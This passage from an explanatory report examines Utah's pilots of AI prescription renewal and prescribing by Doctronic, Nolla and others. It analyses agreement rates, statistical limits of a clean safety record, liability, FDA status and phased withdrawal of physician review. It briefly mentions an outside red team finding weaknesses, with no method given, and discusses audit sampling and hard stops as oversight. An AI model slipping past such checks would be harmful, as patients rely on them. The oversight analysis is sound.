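The same results can therefore give an agreement rate of 91% or 97% for renewals, or 85% if the first physician's views on escalations count too. The 97% includes the second physician's reviews, which could raise the rate but not lower it because they covered only disagreements.

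The 99.2% match with clinicians' treatment plans, which Deseret News (2026) reported as 99% at the launch, comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits, not renewals. In that study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

### What agreement with physicians measures

An agreement rate measures how often a physician, given the information the AI has collected, accepts the AI's decision. A low rate would be a good reason to stop the pilot, but a high rate is less informative because the physician and the AI can both be wrong. If a patient on apixaban forgets to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI may recommend renewal, the physician may approve it, and Doctronic will count the case as an agreement.

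The physicians also work for Doctronic and know what the AI has recommended. They may be conscientious, but their employer can expand the service sooner if they agree with the AI. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation, which addresses one of Mello's criticisms.

The State of Utah says in its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The figures in Fierce can't establish this, because the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned. The claim would be reassuring if two physicians had separately judged the same random sample of cases.

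As in the comparison proposed for Penda's clinics, a better test would hide the AI's decision from the physicians, who should be independent and have the patient's full record. Researchers would then follow the patients for several months to see who suffered side effects, went to hospital or ran out of medicine.

The results may also soon be out of date. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. This could help patients like the 87 in the table who waited for a physician unnecessarily. But a less cautious system may also approve some requests it should escalate, so the 91% would no longer describe it.

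### What a record without serious harm can show

In its status update, the office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is more reassuring the more patients there were. If each patient has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is roughly the highest rate of harm still reasonably compatible with seeing none.

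| Patients without serious harm | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 250 patients without a serious event, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1.2%. At the upper end, 1,200 of every 100,000 patients would suffer serious harm. Even the 1,250 patients in the agreement's first two phases would be too few to show that serious harm affects fewer than one patient in 1,000.

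The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that somebody reports every serious event. A patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may not think to tell Doctronic. Harm can also take weeks to appear after a 90-day renewal.

In the first phase, physicians can also stop the AI's mistakes before patients take the medicine, so a clean record would reflect the work of both. The errors that physicians stopped would be better evidence of how the AI performs on its own. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where physicians and the AI disagreed, and rated none of the reported cases worse than "minor-to-moderate". These ratings don't cover errors that the physicians also missed.

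An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users. That judgment does not cover people trying to get drugs dishonestly, which is one reason the exclusion of controlled substances matters.

### Liability and scope creep

Mello warned that the agreement left Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear, especially because the company's terms of service disclaimed liability. The office's memorandum confirms that she had reason to worry. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

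The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. It now says participants may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure themselves against the AI's errors or set aside their own funds to cover them. This addresses much of the criticism of the contract. Courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable care by an AI, and how much blame belongs to a named doctor who never saw the case.

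Mello also warns of scope creep, in which a company changes or extends an approved tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Pavelle told Fierce that he hopes to add more drugs, including injectables for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe. Good results with tablets would not show that the AI can manage injectables. Requiring each new group of drugs to begin with full physician review would limit the risk.

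Doctors' organizations object to the later phases more than to the first. The AMA's view of AI as an assistive tool is compatible with a physician approving every renewal but not with AI sending renewals directly to the pharmacy. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the medical board in June 2026 to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, told the office that renewals often require individual judgment and that it should not treat them as low-risk administrative work.

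### The FDA's silence

The FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The law firm notes that the agency has previously deferred to state frameworks when state law authorised the conduct. But its silence doesn't amount to approval, and Utah cannot waive federal law on medical devices.

The exemption for clinical decision support would be hard to apply to the later phases, because no professional reviews the AI's decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. The FDA could therefore decide that the software is a device and require evidence of its safety and effectiveness.

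### The October pilots

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced pilots with August AI, Expect Fitness and Nolla Health. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In March, Utah had already approved a pilot with Legion Health to renew psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion's chatbot may not diagnose patients or change their treatment.

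August AI's pilot is similar to Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says the August AI pilot covers renewals of existing, non-controlled medicines for adults in a stable condition. The AI checks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. Prescribers at first review the refills before they are issued, and later review them afterwards.

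Expect Fitness provides physical therapy instead of drugs. Its AI uses a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence or pain after childbirth, and then drafts home exercise plans. Physical therapists review the plans in the first phase. A wrong code could lead to unsuitable exercises, so the therapist needs to check the diagnosis as well as the plan.

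Nolla's pilot gives AI the most authority over medicines. A patient photographs their face from five angles, and the AI scores the severity of the acne and chooses a cream or gel. Nolla already sold a $59-a-month acne service in which clinicians reviewed the treatment plans, according to Beauty Independent's *Fresh Off $4.5M Raise, This AI Startup Offers Acne Care*. In the pilot, the AI may eventually issue a first prescription before any clinician sees the case.

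The AI may not prescribe tablets. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The office calls these rules "hard stops".

### How Nolla's rules withdraw sign-off

Nolla's agreement phases out physician sign-off in three stages. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them retrospectively every week. In the third, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

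To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no missed hard stops, and the office's approval. Doctronic's original agreement set no standard that the company could fail. Nolla must also report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, after which physicians must again approve every prescription in advance.

Whether a company meets the 95% threshold depends heavily on what counts as agreement. Doctronic would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%) but pass if second opinions were included (97%). Nolla has two physicians in its first stage, so the state should specify whether one approval is enough. The number of cases also matters. If physicians agreed with 190 of 200 prescriptions, the measured rate would be 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 91%.

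The requirement to miss no hard stops is sensible, but it is a stronger test when more patients should trigger one. Suppose Nolla handles 300 patients, of whom 30 are pregnant or have another condition that rules out treatment. If the AI catches all 30, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on its miss rate of 10% (3/30), not 1% (3/300). The state could get a tighter estimate by adding several hundred simulated patients who should trigger a hard stop.

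In the third stage, reviewing a 10% sample of prescriptions would reveal common problems but few rare ones, as with a small audit of DERM's discharges. If Nolla issues 500 prescriptions a month and physicians would dispute 5% of them, the sample would include two or three of the 25 disputed prescriptions. If one prescription in 1,000 has a serious error, one would occur every two months but appear in the sample only about every 20 months, so Nolla would probably learn of most serious errors from patients.

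These limits may be acceptable for acne creams, since many disputed prescriptions would cause nothing worse than irritated skin. The same limits would be much harder to defend for blood thinners. The office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

### From a temporary pilot to a licence

The sandbox can only postpone the decision on whether AI should be allowed to prescribe permanently. Utah's slides for the medical board list licensing AI as one option. Under this option, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would enforce standards afterwards. Another option is to keep AI under physician collaboration and oversight. The state also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

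Nolla's stages resemble a residency, in which a junior doctor gradually works with less supervision. But a company can replace its model overnight after it has qualified, so a licence for AI would have to specify which changes require a new assessment. Suspending the licence would stop every copy of the software at once, which would protect patients from a dangerous fault but could leave thousands without renewals on the same day.

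The AMA's November policy rejects physician licences for AI, while the bills in Iowa and Idaho would create licences for AI medical services. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a US House bill, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Requiring both would close a gap in Utah's approach, because a state could no longer rely on a company's promise to collect the evidence later. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

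Other states may try pilots first. Arizona and Texas had AI sandboxes by January 2026 and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic has already talked to regulators in Arizona. If several states ran similar pilots and counted errors the same way, they could combine their results and reach 3,000 patients much sooner than Utah alone.
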